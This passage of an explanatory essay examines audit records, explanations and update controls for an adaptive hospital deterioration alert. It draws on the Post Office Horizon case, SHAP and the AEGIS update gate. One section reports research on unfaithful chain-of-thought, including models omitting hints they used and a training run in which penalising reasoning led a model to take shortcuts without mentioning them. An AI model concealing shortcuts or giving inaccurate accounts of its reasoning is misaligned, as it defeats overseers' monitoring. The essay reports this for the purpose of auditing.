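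Kroll and colleagues use these tools to establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs that would let the public verify that the same policy governed every decision. On the ward, the threshold changes every night, so the policy that stays constant would have to be the procedure for updating it. The supplier could commit to that procedure once, then prove each night that the procedure had produced the new threshold from the old one and the stored data. The proof would not show that the procedure was good or that the data were correct.

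The main obstacle has been computing time. In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) estimate that general-purpose tools could need hundreds of hours to prove a single answer from Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their system handles many types of model and is up to six times faster than a general-purpose one. Tools built for one type of model are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, which works only for language models, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from the same model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layers of the model so many machines can work on it at once.

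The 2026 paper that timed zkLLM also describes a much faster method. It commits to the intermediate values with a Merkle tree, which takes about six milliseconds, and then opens only the values along a path through the network. But the checker receives the model weights on that path, so the supplier gives up some secrecy. Another way to save time is to make commitments for every case and produce full proofs only for the disputed ones.

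Proving that an update followed the rules is harder, because training repeats its calculations many times. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. Their method skips the training and proves how well the finished model performs on a test. The supplier commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test cases, so the supplier cannot tune the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but these times exclude the rest of the proof. The method also works on a copy of the model with rounded weights. An auditor could use it to confirm that a new version passed a test, but not to find out which data had changed it.

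The ward's nightly update is far simpler than training a language model, because the program only has to count how many of a week's 20,160 scores would reach each possible threshold. Proving that the count is correct should take little computation, although this is inferred from the amount of arithmetic, not measured. For most hospitals, it would be simpler still to have an expert trusted by both sides inspect the supplier's system in confidence. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense where the parties cannot agree on an expert, or where a supplier has to convince many outsiders.

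### When the supplier holds the evidence

Sealed records are useful only to people who can get them. The outside auditor needs the hashes, the family needs its relative's decision record, and the safety committee needs the update records and the data behind them. If the hospital bought the alert, the supplier may hold much of this on its own computers.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe this as a common problem. They point out that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence because several suppliers each hold part of it. Its own logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Ojewale and colleagues propose that all the organisations in such a chain use shared identifiers and a common event format. The hospital could then match "settings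 104" in its own log to the supplier's entry for the same settings, but the supplier would still have to agree to show that entry.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

In the UK Post Office's well-documented Horizon scandal, audit data existed but did not protect the people who were blamed. Horizon was an accounting system, neither AI nor adaptive, that Fujitsu ran to record transactions in post office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch, although software faults could produce false shortfalls. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty, as Payne reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (2025). In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), published in July, the chair wrote that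 the other five volumes of his report were still months from completion. For now, the details come from evidence to the inquiry, much of it from Fujitsu, which has an interest in how the blame is shared.

Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, quotes a contract requirement for an audit trail that "cannot be altered or deleted". When Fujitsu archived data, it computed a check value, which served the same purpose as a hash, and stored it in a separate database. It compared the data with this value on retrieval. This check could reveal altered data but not recover lost data. In 2001, Fujitsu discovered that tapes at both of its data centres had failed for the same six days of the previous August. A courier then lost one of the tapes.

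The check values also could not reveal transactions that had never reached the archive. An end-of-day routine could lock a branch's message store for 30 seconds. Other programs trying to write to it gave up after ten seconds, and the software discarded their messages, but the person at the counter saw the transaction complete as normal. The fault was in the live system from May 2007 to November 2008. A separate event log recorded the lock, so Fujitsu could look for affected cases by comparing the log with the archive. Patterson reports that Fujitsu checked 195 data requests, found 27 instances of the fault and concluded that none had affected a branch's transactions or balancing. Fujitsu drafted a description of the problem for its witness statements in January 2009, but the Post Office asked for it to be left out.

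Errors also arose when staff copied data out of the archive, so a court could receive a faulty copy even if the archive itself was sound. In 2003, a server dropped 11,135 entries from one extract because the request exceeded its storage limit. After an upgrade in 2010, the software stopped removing duplicate transactions, and about 35 per cent of the extracts made since then might have contained duplicates.

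Fujitsu could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office accepted this in the Court of Appeal, according to *Report to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (Atkinson, 2023), written by a barrister who examined prosecutions for the inquiry as an independent expert. A hash chain with its latest hash lodged with an outside party would have exposed edits to old entries, but not newly inserted transactions, which would have received valid hashes like any others.

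In many cases, these weaknesses made no difference because nobody looked at the data. Fujitsu (2024) told the inquiry in closing submissions that the Post Office had apparently obtained no audit data in eight of the case studies. Some investigators did not know they could request it, and others admitted they had no training in reading it. Atkinson, who did not share Fujitsu's stake in the outcome, also found that the Post Office had disclosed either no audit data or less than was necessary. The Post Office seems to have expected defendants to identify what was wrong with Horizon first, which they could hardly do without the data.

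Better access alone might not have been enough. Patterson could not confirm that the extracts would have shown a subpostmaster whether Horizon was working correctly. The extracts listed a branch's transactions, but a subpostmaster would also have needed to know about the faults Fujitsu and the Post Office had found.

### Securing access in advance

The Horizon contract capped how many data requests a year Fujitsu had to support with analysis and witness statements, and raising the cap could raise the annual charge. Some investigators testified that this led them to ask for less, while others noticed only delays. Fujitsu argues that the Post Office had agreed to the limits and could have renegotiated them. A hospital negotiating a contract for an adaptive system can avoid the problem by having the supplier deliver a copy of every decision record and update record as the system writes it.

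The contract should also make the supplier keep its own data for as long as disputes are likely. Fujitsu at first kept audit data for 18 months, then extended this to seven years from 2004. When the inquiry asked in 2023 for the original data behind a February 2004 spreadsheet from a disputed branch, Fujitsu no longer had them. Another useful term would require the supplier to report any fault that could make the records wrong or incomplete, and allow the hospital to pass the report on to patients and courts. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get such terms, and they achieve little if its staff never use them.

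Under an escrow agreement, an independent third party holds a copy of the software and releases it in agreed circumstances, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or a formal investigation. A copy of an adaptive system quickly goes out of date and cannot reproduce decisions made after the system changes, so the supplier would have to deposit the new settings every night. Somebody should also test occasionally that the deposited version runs and gives the recorded output for a known case. If the product depends on a language model rented from another company, the supplier probably cannot deposit that model.

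A regulator with the power to demand records can see material that a supplier would refuse to show a customer. It can also compare hospitals and notice that the same update preceded missed alerts in several of them. But it cannot obtain records that nobody kept, and its investigation may take years. Confidentiality rules may prevent it from showing the family what it found.

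## Do explanations make a changing system less opaque?

Even with complete, unaltered records, the safety committee may not understand why the alert behaved as it did. Suppliers often offer an explanation, usually a list of the readings that pushed a score up or down. Whether such a list helps depends on why the system is opaque.

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. First, a company or state may keep its system secret. Second, people may lack the technical knowledge to read it. The third form comes from the characteristics and scale of machine learning, which can prevent even experts from understanding a system. An adaptive system also changes over time, so a nurse who fully understood the ward alert on Monday would have been wrong about it by Thursday.

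Explanations help most when people lack technical expertise. A nurse who cannot read the model's code can still use an explanation that a score is high mainly because the patient is breathing fast. Explanations also reduce complexity by condensing many calculations into a few numbers, although this loses detail. They do little about secrecy, because the supplier decides what to explain. They reduce the opacity that comes from change only if they explain the change itself, which the usual methods do not do.

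### Dividing a score among its inputs

The best-known of these methods is SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff, with each input receiving its average marginal contribution over all coalitions of inputs. In practice, the software starts from a typical patient's score, substitutes the actual patient's readings one by one, and records how much each substitution changes the score. The size of each change depends on the order of substitution, so the software averages over all the orders.

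Suppose the ward's five readings form three groups: breathing (rate and oxygen saturation), circulation (pulse and blood pressure) and temperature. These are invented scores for Monday's patient, with typical values standing in for any readings left out:

| Actual readings used | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.09 |
| breathing | 0.17 |
| circulation | 0.14 |
| temperature | 0.11 |
| breathing and circulation | 0.29 |
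| breathing and temperature | 0.20 |
| circulation and temperature | 0.17 |
| all three | 0.33 |

There are six possible orders. Breathing comes first in two of them and adds 0.08 each time. It adds 0.15 when it follows circulation alone, 0.09 when it follows temperature alone, and 0.16 in the two orders where it comes last. Its SHAP value is therefore

(2 × 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.16) / 6 = 0.12

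The same calculation gives 0.09 for circulation and 0.03 for temperature. The three values add up to 0.24, the difference between the typical score of 0.09 and this patient's 0.33.

The table shows that with normal breathing the patient's score would have dropped by 0.16, to 0.17, because fast breathing raises the score more when circulation is also poor. A nurse could easily misread the SHAP value of 0.12 as the size of this drop, but a SHAP value is an average over hypothetical patients. It also does not show what treatment would achieve.

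The values also depend on which patients count as typical. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work that found SHAP sensitive to the choice of reference data. If the ward used last week's patients as its reference and they were sicker than usual, the typical score might be 0.12, which would leave only 0.21 to divide. The explanation would change although the patient and the model had not. A hospital that keeps explanations in its decision records should therefore also keep the reference data.

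### Why Monday's explanation also fits Thursday

On Thursday, the same model received the same readings. With the same reference patients, the attributions are identical:

| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Breathing | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Circulation | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Temperature | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Score | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Score minus threshold | +0.03 | −0.03 |
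| Alert | yes | no |

SHAP explains the score, so it misses a change to the threshold, which the program applies afterwards. An explanation of the whole model version would miss the change too. Analysts usually produce one by averaging the size of each input's SHAP values over many patients. This shows which inputs the model relies on in general, and for Model 7 those stayed the same all week.

The committee needs an explanation of what changed between two versions. The patient's score stayed at 0.33 while the threshold rose from 0.30 to 0.36, so the margin over the threshold fell from +0.03 to −0.03. According to the update records, the threshold rose by 0.02 on Monday night, 0.03 on Tuesday night and 0.01 on Wednesday night. Tuesday night's update removed the patient's alert because it raised the threshold from 0.32 to 0.35, above the patient's score. The committee can identify that update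 without SHAP and question a manager about it.

A change in score is harder to explain when both the patient and the model have changed. Suppose a patient scores 0.33 on Monday and 0.29 on Thursday, after the model has been retrained. The hospital can run each day's readings through both stored versions. If Thursday's readings score 0.36 on the old model and Monday's score 0.27 on the new one, the change in the patient's condition raised the score by 0.03 on the old model and 0.02 on the new one, an average of 0.025. The change of model lowered it by 0.06 on Monday's readings and 0.07 on Thursday's, an average of 0.065. Together, the two averages account for the whole fall of 0.04. This is the SHAP calculation again, with "patient" and "model" as the two players. It works only if the hospital can still run the old version.

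Recalibration can go unnoticed in the same way as a change to the threshold. A nightly correction of −0.27 lowers the log-odds of the typical patient and the actual patient equally. If the software explains the log-odds instead of the score, every attribution stays the same even though the alert disappears.

### How reliable are attributions?

Three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), accept in *The Attribution Impossibility* that SHAP correctly computes what it is designed to compute for any one model. But the result may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what the model depends on. They cite a 2024 result by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can rank inputs wrongly in models built from true-or-false conditions.

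In their own work, they retrained models on the same data with a different random seed and checked whether the ranking of inputs by importance remained stable. The ranking was unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and they consider this a low estimate because their survey would have missed many unstable cases.

The cause is correlation between inputs. Suppose the ward's model used both the current pulse and its average over the past hour. Gradient boosting, a common type of model, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. If the first tree happens to use the current pulse, the hourly average adds little, and the current pulse gets most of the credit. With another seed, the hourly average could get most of it instead. Caraker and colleagues tested this with 50 models on simulated signals. A raw signal and its rolling average, which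 were almost perfectly correlated, swapped places about half the time.

They also proved that no ranking method can avoid the problem entirely. Two equally good models may rely on different inputs, one more on the current pulse and the other more on the hourly average. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either put one input first, which misrepresents one of the models, or leave the two inputs unranked. Changing tools is therefore unlikely to help, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) gives SHAP higher stability scores than the alternatives it compared.

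Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between inputs that cannot be separated, which brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. This approach suits a general statement about what predicts deterioration, but the ward ran a single model, model 7, on Thursday. To explain that patient's score, the committee needs the attributions of the model that produced it, even if a retrained model might have behaved differently.

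Instability does more harm when people compare versions. After a retraining, a manager may see that oxygen saturation now ranks above breathing rate and conclude that the ward's patients have changed, when only the random seed used in training has changed. The hospital can check by retraining the old version several times on its old data with different seeds. If the ranking changes as much between those runs, the new ranking is not evidence that the patients have changed.

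An accurate and stable attribution may still not help anyone catch a mistake. To test whether it does, researchers have to give some users the advice with the explanation and others only the advice, and include cases where the advice is wrong. The study of Decision2Care by Bao and colleagues made no such comparison. An explanation could also make bad advice more convincing and so increase over-reliance. Explanations that come with alerts don't help when the system fails to alert, as it did on Thursday.

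### A readable model or a well-tested one?

One response is to use simpler models instead of explaining complex ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, rather than explanations added afterwards. The ward alert has only five inputs, so a points system might be enough, with a set number of points for each sign, such as fast breathing or low blood pressure. If an update raised the points for a fast pulse from two to three, the committee could see this by comparing the two versions.

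The case for complex models is that they may catch more patients than simpler ones, and that testing can establish this without anyone following the calculation. A model can be audited without being explainable, although Verma and colleagues list the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing. For some tasks, there is no alternative model whose calculation people can follow. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have made language models easier to analyse by setting most of their internal connections to zero, but this reduced performance. Recovering that performance would require much larger models, which is currently impractical.

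With five vital signs as inputs, the hospital can build both an interpretable model and a complex one and compare them on its own past patients. If the complex model catches no more deteriorations at the same number of alerts, there is little reason to accept its opacity.

Frequent updates strengthen the case for the readable model because they leave too little time for thorough testing. Wednesday's new threshold caught 28 of the week's 46 known deteriorations, or 61 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. A hospital needs months of data to measure a version's performance precisely, which it can't collect for a version that lasts one night. A complex model that stays fixed between well-tested releases is easier to defend than one that changes daily. Readable models also need testing. Anyone could have read the ward's threshold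 rule, but it still removed alerts for patients who needed them.

### Can written reasoning serve as an audit record?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to make them less opaque, and a system built on such a model could add a paragraph of reasons to every decision record. Many developers already rely on such text. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 research papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025, using a language model to classify them and further checks for the high-stakes fields. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the main claims depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

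A model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by slipping an answer into the question as a hint and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint when the model used it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Another study they cite found 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, so the figure depends heavily on the test. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current models may well differ.

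Other researchers examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It combined ordinary addition with a kind of memorised table for numbers of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Training helps to explain why a model's explanation can differ from its computation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that developers reward reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it is a valid derivation of them.

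Some researchers think the hint tests are too harsh. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites the objection that a model may omit an influential hint because it has limited space, which would make its account incomplete rather than false. The distinction matters little to an auditor, who will look for the cause in the wrong place if a planted answer determined the recommendation and the record doesn't mention it.

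Reading a model's reasoning carefully does not reliably show which steps affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point in the text and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in nearly the same words. The first check made no difference, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the restarts revealed. The study used small models and mostly mathematics, so the numbers may not carry over to medical advice, but the method would. An organisation that can run the model itself could use it to examine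 a disputed case.

Written reasoning deserves more trust when the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues found that nearly all answers to hard competition problems contained at least one step that changed the outcome, while fewer answers to easier problems did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of reasoning to task difficulty, and tests it by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the model follows them. If this holds for AI advisers in the workplace, the reasons recorded for routine cases, which are the majority, are the least likely to have affected the answer.

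Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, so the model was not taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

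A hospital that buys an adviser should therefore ask whether the supplier penalised or rewarded the reasoning during training. The hospital could also create the same pressure itself if an adaptive adviser learned from nurses' ratings of its reasons. The adviser might then learn to write reasons that nurses like, regardless of what produced the advice. None of these studies tested that case, but the mechanism would be much the same.

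The committee can still test the stated reasons. Suppose an adviser recommended leaving a patient until the morning round and cited a steady blood pressure. The committee can rerun the case several times with a falling blood pressure. If the advice stays the same, the stated reason probably had little effect on it. The committee can then change something the explanation didn't mention, such as a note that the ward is short of staff. If the advice changes, the explanation left out an influence. Passing both checks doesn't prove that the explanation is complete, because the committee can only test the influences it thinks of.

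## How can an organisation limit what a system changes by itself?

The replay showed that the ward's program worked as designed all week. The fault was that the hospital had no rule to stop it from raising the threshold to 0.36. The hospital could have frozen the alert, required a person to approve each new version, let the program make changes within set limits, or let it learn freely as long as its outputs stayed within fixed bounds.

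### From freezing to free learning

A frozen alert would have kept its threshold of 0.30, and Thursday's patient would have triggered it. The hospital would also have had months to test the version in use. But a frozen system keeps applying what it learned from old data, even after conditions change. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) stud­ies the Danish Business Authority, which runs Denmark's business register and uses machine learning to detect mistakes and fraud. A case worker there recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud, but said it no longer made sense to look for bakeries. A model trained during that earlier period and then frozen would still flag them.

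The agency lets its models change only when people retrain them. It decided against online learning because uncontrolled new data could introduce bias or teach a model the quirks of recent cases. Case workers evaluate the models and help retrain them, and a steering committee decides which ones go into use. This takes a lot of expert time, although one case worker said training a model had helped him understand it. Case workers can also change the threshold of some models, or "mute" a model whose output has become useless. A reviewer needs update records for these changes too, even though people made them.

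Whoever approves a release needs evidence. Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, describe a bank that ran each new lending model on 100 existing client files and had relationship managers compare its recommendations with their own judgements. Where the two differed, the developers investigated whether the difference reflected a real pattern or overfitting to oddities in the data. A trial of this size can reveal common faults but may well miss rare ones. If a fault affects one client in a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 files will show it.

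Approving each release works for monthly or quarterly updates, but a manager who had to approve a new threshold every night would probably soon stop looking at the figures. With change limits, she approves the updating procedure and its bounds once, and the program then makes changes within those bounds without further approval. Regulators' change-control plans for medical devices follow the same idea.

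A limit on the threshold's total movement would have worked better for the hospital than a limit on each night's movement. A nightly limit of 0.03 would have allowed all three updates, which moved the threshold by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. With an approved range of 0.27 to 0.33, the program would have had to stop at 0.33 on Tuesday night, and Thursday's patient, who scored exactly 0.33, would still have triggered an alert. The program should also notify a manager when it reaches a limit, since this means the ward has changed more than anyone expected.

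Someone then needs the authority to approve larger changes. At another bank that Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed, a committee records the risk level of each AI use, the checks it requires, and who may approve changes to the model and under what conditions. The bank built these requirements into its credit-approval software so that relationship managers could not skip a check. Both the business side and the risk department had to agree to any exception.

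The loosest arrangement lets the system learn without restriction while separate, fixed code checks its outputs. The ward could let its model learn from every case but have the fixed code page a nurse whenever a patient's breathing rate reached 30 or systolic blood pressure fell below 90. Such a rule is easy to test because it never changes, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Thursday's patient had a breathing rate of 24 and a blood pressure of 98, so the rule would not have paged a nurse. Nobody can predict what the system will recommend within the limits set by the fixed code, and Grote and colleagues argue that self-adaptation reduces control even for the experts who build such systems.

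### Operating envelopes

An organisation can also limit the conditions in which a system works. Asatiani and colleagues borrow the idea of an envelope from robotics, where it means the space a robot arm can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor and keep people out, so the robot does not have to recognise them. They take five kinds of envelope for AI from earlier work by Robbins. The ward examples here are invented.

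| Envelope | What it limits | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | the situations in which the system works | adult patients only |
| Training data | the examples it learns from | only cases whose outcome a clinician has checked |
| Input | the data it receives | only readings less than 15 minutes old |
| Output | what it may do | page a nurse, but never cancel a check |
| Function | the purposes it may serve | spotting deterioration, but never ranking nurses |

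The Danish agency found that it needed a boundary envelope when an outside evaluator gave its signature checker a picture of a wooden toy animal. The model, which had been trained only on documents, classified the picture as a signed document. The agency then added a filter to remove images that were not documents. It also kept a case worker as the last check on customer-facing models, who could look for the signature without understanding how the model had found it.

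The training-data envelope is especially important for an adaptive system because each day's cases shape the next version. If a faulty monitor sends wrong readings for a week, a system without this envelope will learn from them.

The researchers saw four of the five envelopes at the agency. They found no discussion of the fifth, the function envelope, probably because the law already fixed what each system was for. The study shows that a public body can work this way, but it did not measure whether the envelopes reduced errors or how well they worked over the years. The agency half funded one of the researchers, a doctoral student.

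### Which systems need which controls?

Lanzolla and colleagues base their answer on whether a system learns while in use and how far its errors can spread. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed senior staff at seven organisations, including Microsoft, Nasdaq and several banks, and compared the results with documents from more than 40 other financial institutions.

| | Narrow: errors stay within one task | Wide: errors spread across functions or organisations |
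|---|---|---|
| Static | rules and tests before release | the same, plus controls on how errors spread |
| Adaptive | rules and tests, plus checks on outcomes after release | all of these controls |

Checks after release include auditing how the system treats different groups and reviewing cases where its advice proved wrong. Ways to control how far a change spreads include mapping which other systems depend on the system's output. A ward alert has a narrow reach if one hospital runs it, but a wide reach if a supplier sends the same update to forty hospitals overnight.

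The typology classes a system as static if it adjusts how it applies its rules without changing how its variables relate to one another. A program that moves only a threshold would probably count as static and so get the lightest controls. This is a weakness for systems like the ward alert, where a threshold silenced Thursday's alert. The interviews also show only what large, mostly financial organisations say they do, not whether it works.

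*What it takes to control AI by design* (2026), a paper on human oversight, proposes separating a stable mode from an adaptive mode, each with its own control loop. People oversee the system in the stable mode, and people and machine learn from each other in the adaptive mode. The paper reports high and consistent performance when this approach is applied to text classification. On the ward, the alert could run on fixed settings for a month while the program only logged the changes it would have made. Nurses and analysts would then review these proposals alongside the missed patients and false alarms, and approve new settings for the next month. The alert would respond more slowly to changes on the ward, but each version would last long enough for the hospital to test it.

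### How small losses add up

Many organisations would naturally compare a new version with the one it replaces. Suppose the hospital tests every version on the same 1,000 past deteriorations and accepts a new one if its sensitivity, the share of deteriorations it catches, is at most 0.015 below that of the previous version. Ten updates then lose 0.014 each:

| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since first version | Compared with previous version | Compared with first version |
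|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.800 | – | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.786 | 0.014 | 0.014 | pass | pass |
| Update 2 | 0.772 | 0.014 | 0.028 | pass | fail |
| Update 3 | 0.758 | 0.014 | 0.042 | pass | fail |
| Update 10 | 0.660 | 0.014 | 0.140 | pass | fail |

Every update passes the comparison with its predecessor, yet the tenth version misses 140 more of the 1,000 patients than the first did. If the hospital compared each update with a fixed reference, an approved performance level that does not change, it would reject the second update and keep the version with a sensitivity of 0.786.

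A system can gradually get worse through a series of updates that are each acceptable on their own. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug testing. They count an update as acceptable if at least one performance measure improves and none falls by more than a set margin. Suppose each update raises an alert's threshold, which reduces false alarms but lowers sensitivity by slightly less than the margin. Every update meets the rule, yet the alert misses more and more real cases. Suppliers may also release updates that improve nothing, for instance because competitors find it harder to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

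Some risk remains even with a fixed reference, because tests make mistakes. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of harmful updates. If a supplier submits twenty and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A fixed reference also allows a system that has improved to get worse again. If sensitivity had risen from 0.80 to 0.86, a later version at 0.79 would still pass. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with both the fixed reference and the best version it has approved.

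Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies. Performance regularly declined under simple policies that ran the same test each time without controlling the total number of errors. Their alternative policies, which control the risk of wrong approvals across the whole series of tests, limited the decline and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simpler policies would have approved. But the simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that error guarantees of this kind fail when the population changes, which is the usual reason for having an adaptive system.

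The ward also needs enough cases to apply any such limit. A week's data contain about 46 known deteriorations, so missing one more patient lowers the measured sensitivity by 0.022, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.015. The program can use the latest week to choose a new threshold, but the hospital needs a much larger, separate set of past cases to decide whether to accept it.

### AEGIS, a gate for new versions

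Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to make such decisions automatically. One module manages the data, a second measures performance and a third decides what to do. The data module keeps a fixed test set that the model never trains on. AEGIS first uses each new batch of patient data to check for changes, then adds it to the training data for the next version.

The decision module checks each new version in a set order. In the sepsis trial, it first rejected any version with a sensitivity below 0.65. It then sent a version to clinical review if its sensitivity was below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the fixed reference, or if its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly clears) was below 0.60. It gave conditional approval, with extra monitoring, if the incoming data had shifted moderately. It approved any remaining version that passed some further checks, such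 as fairness between groups.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs poorly on the new batch or if the incoming data have changed drastically. The hospital can therefore learn that its current version is at risk even when the new one is acceptable.

The researchers tried this on the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, and later added some patients from another hospital. The trial had 11 assessments, numbered 0 to 10. The drift score is the share of the 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has changed significantly.

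| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (first model) | 0.723 | 0.000 | approve |
| 1–5 | ordinary batches from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.000 | approve |
| 6 | half from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | conditional approval |
| 7 | clean batch | 0.702 | 0.000 | clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted readings | 0.697 | 1.000 | approve, with alarm |
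| 9 | clean batch | 0.824 | 0.029 | approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with many false labels and added noise | 0.428 | 1.000 | reject, with alarm |

In Assessment 7, AEGIS sent the version to clinicians because of the fixed reference. The version's sensitivity of 0.702 was well above the minimum, but it was 0.021 below the first model's 0.723. The decision was close. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training data, that drop amounts to seven or eight patients. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the patients at random, AEGIS reached the same decision only 59 per cent of the time.

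At assessment 8, AEGIS approved a version with an even lower sensitivity, 0.026 below the reference. Under the published rule, that gap should have sent the version to review. The paper attributes the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, but its main text does not explain how the deferral works. The paper also argues that the alarm strengthens the case for deploying the new version. This is doubtful, because the new version had passed a test on the old, undistorted patient data. If the ward's monitors were sending distorted readings, the hospital would need to repair them before it changed the model.

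The most serious result came at assessment 10, when the new version was unusable and the old one was failing on the incoming data. A system whose only check was a minimum sensitivity would also have rejected the new version, but it would not have warned anyone that the old one was failing.

The rules have other gaps. The fixed reference protected sensitivity but not specificity, which fell from 0.933 in the first model to 0.856 at assessment 9. The share of patients without sepsis who would have set off a false alarm rose from about 7 to 14 per cent, and AEGIS approved the version without flagging the change. A drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as moderate and leads to extra monitoring, and a score above 0.90 sets off the alarm. A score of 0.80 triggers neither by itself. The paper describes this gap as a deliberate buffer, but it means a larger change in the data can get less monitoring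 than a smaller one.

The researchers designed assessments 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results show that the logic mostly worked as intended, but not how well it would handle unexpected situations. They tested the drift score separately on real differences between two hospitals. Every batch of 100 patients from the second hospital scored higher than every such batch from the first, but their average score was only 0.153, about half the trigger level of 0.30. The second hospital's score reached that level in 11 per cent of batches of 200 patients and in all batches of 500. No batch from the first hospital caused a false alarm. A ward that admits six patients a day would need about twelve weeks to collect 500, so it would have to set a lower trigger or combine evidence from several wards.

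AEGIS has not run in a live hospital. Its thresholds are illustrative, and the sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay, so it did not predict sepsis in advance. The drift score measures changes in the inputs but not concept drift, in which the same readings come to indicate a different risk. A fall in performance may hint at concept drift, but only after the outcomes are known.

A second trial, on brain scans, shows gradual decline in real data. The model outlined tumours and was scored on how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts. AEGIS compared each new version with the last approved one and allowed no drop in score. It approved versions 3 to 7 as the score rose from 0.690 to 0.742, then rejected the next five, whose scores fell as low as 0.698. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if AEGIS had allowed a drop of up to 0.019. All five declining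 versions would have passed if each had been compared with the last approved version, but only the first would have passed if they had all been compared with the fixed score of 0.742.

### Trial runs, staged release and rollback

Before the threshold of 0.35 took effect, the hospital could have run the new version in the background for a week to see how it behaved with current patients and staff, which a test on past cases cannot show. In this arrangement, called shadow mode, both versions score every patient but only the old one pages nurses. The hospital would then have had a list of every patient who scored from 0.32 up to just under 0.35, for whom the new version would not have paged a nurse. A nurse could have checked how many of them needed attention, but not what would have happened without a visit, because the old version had sent someone.

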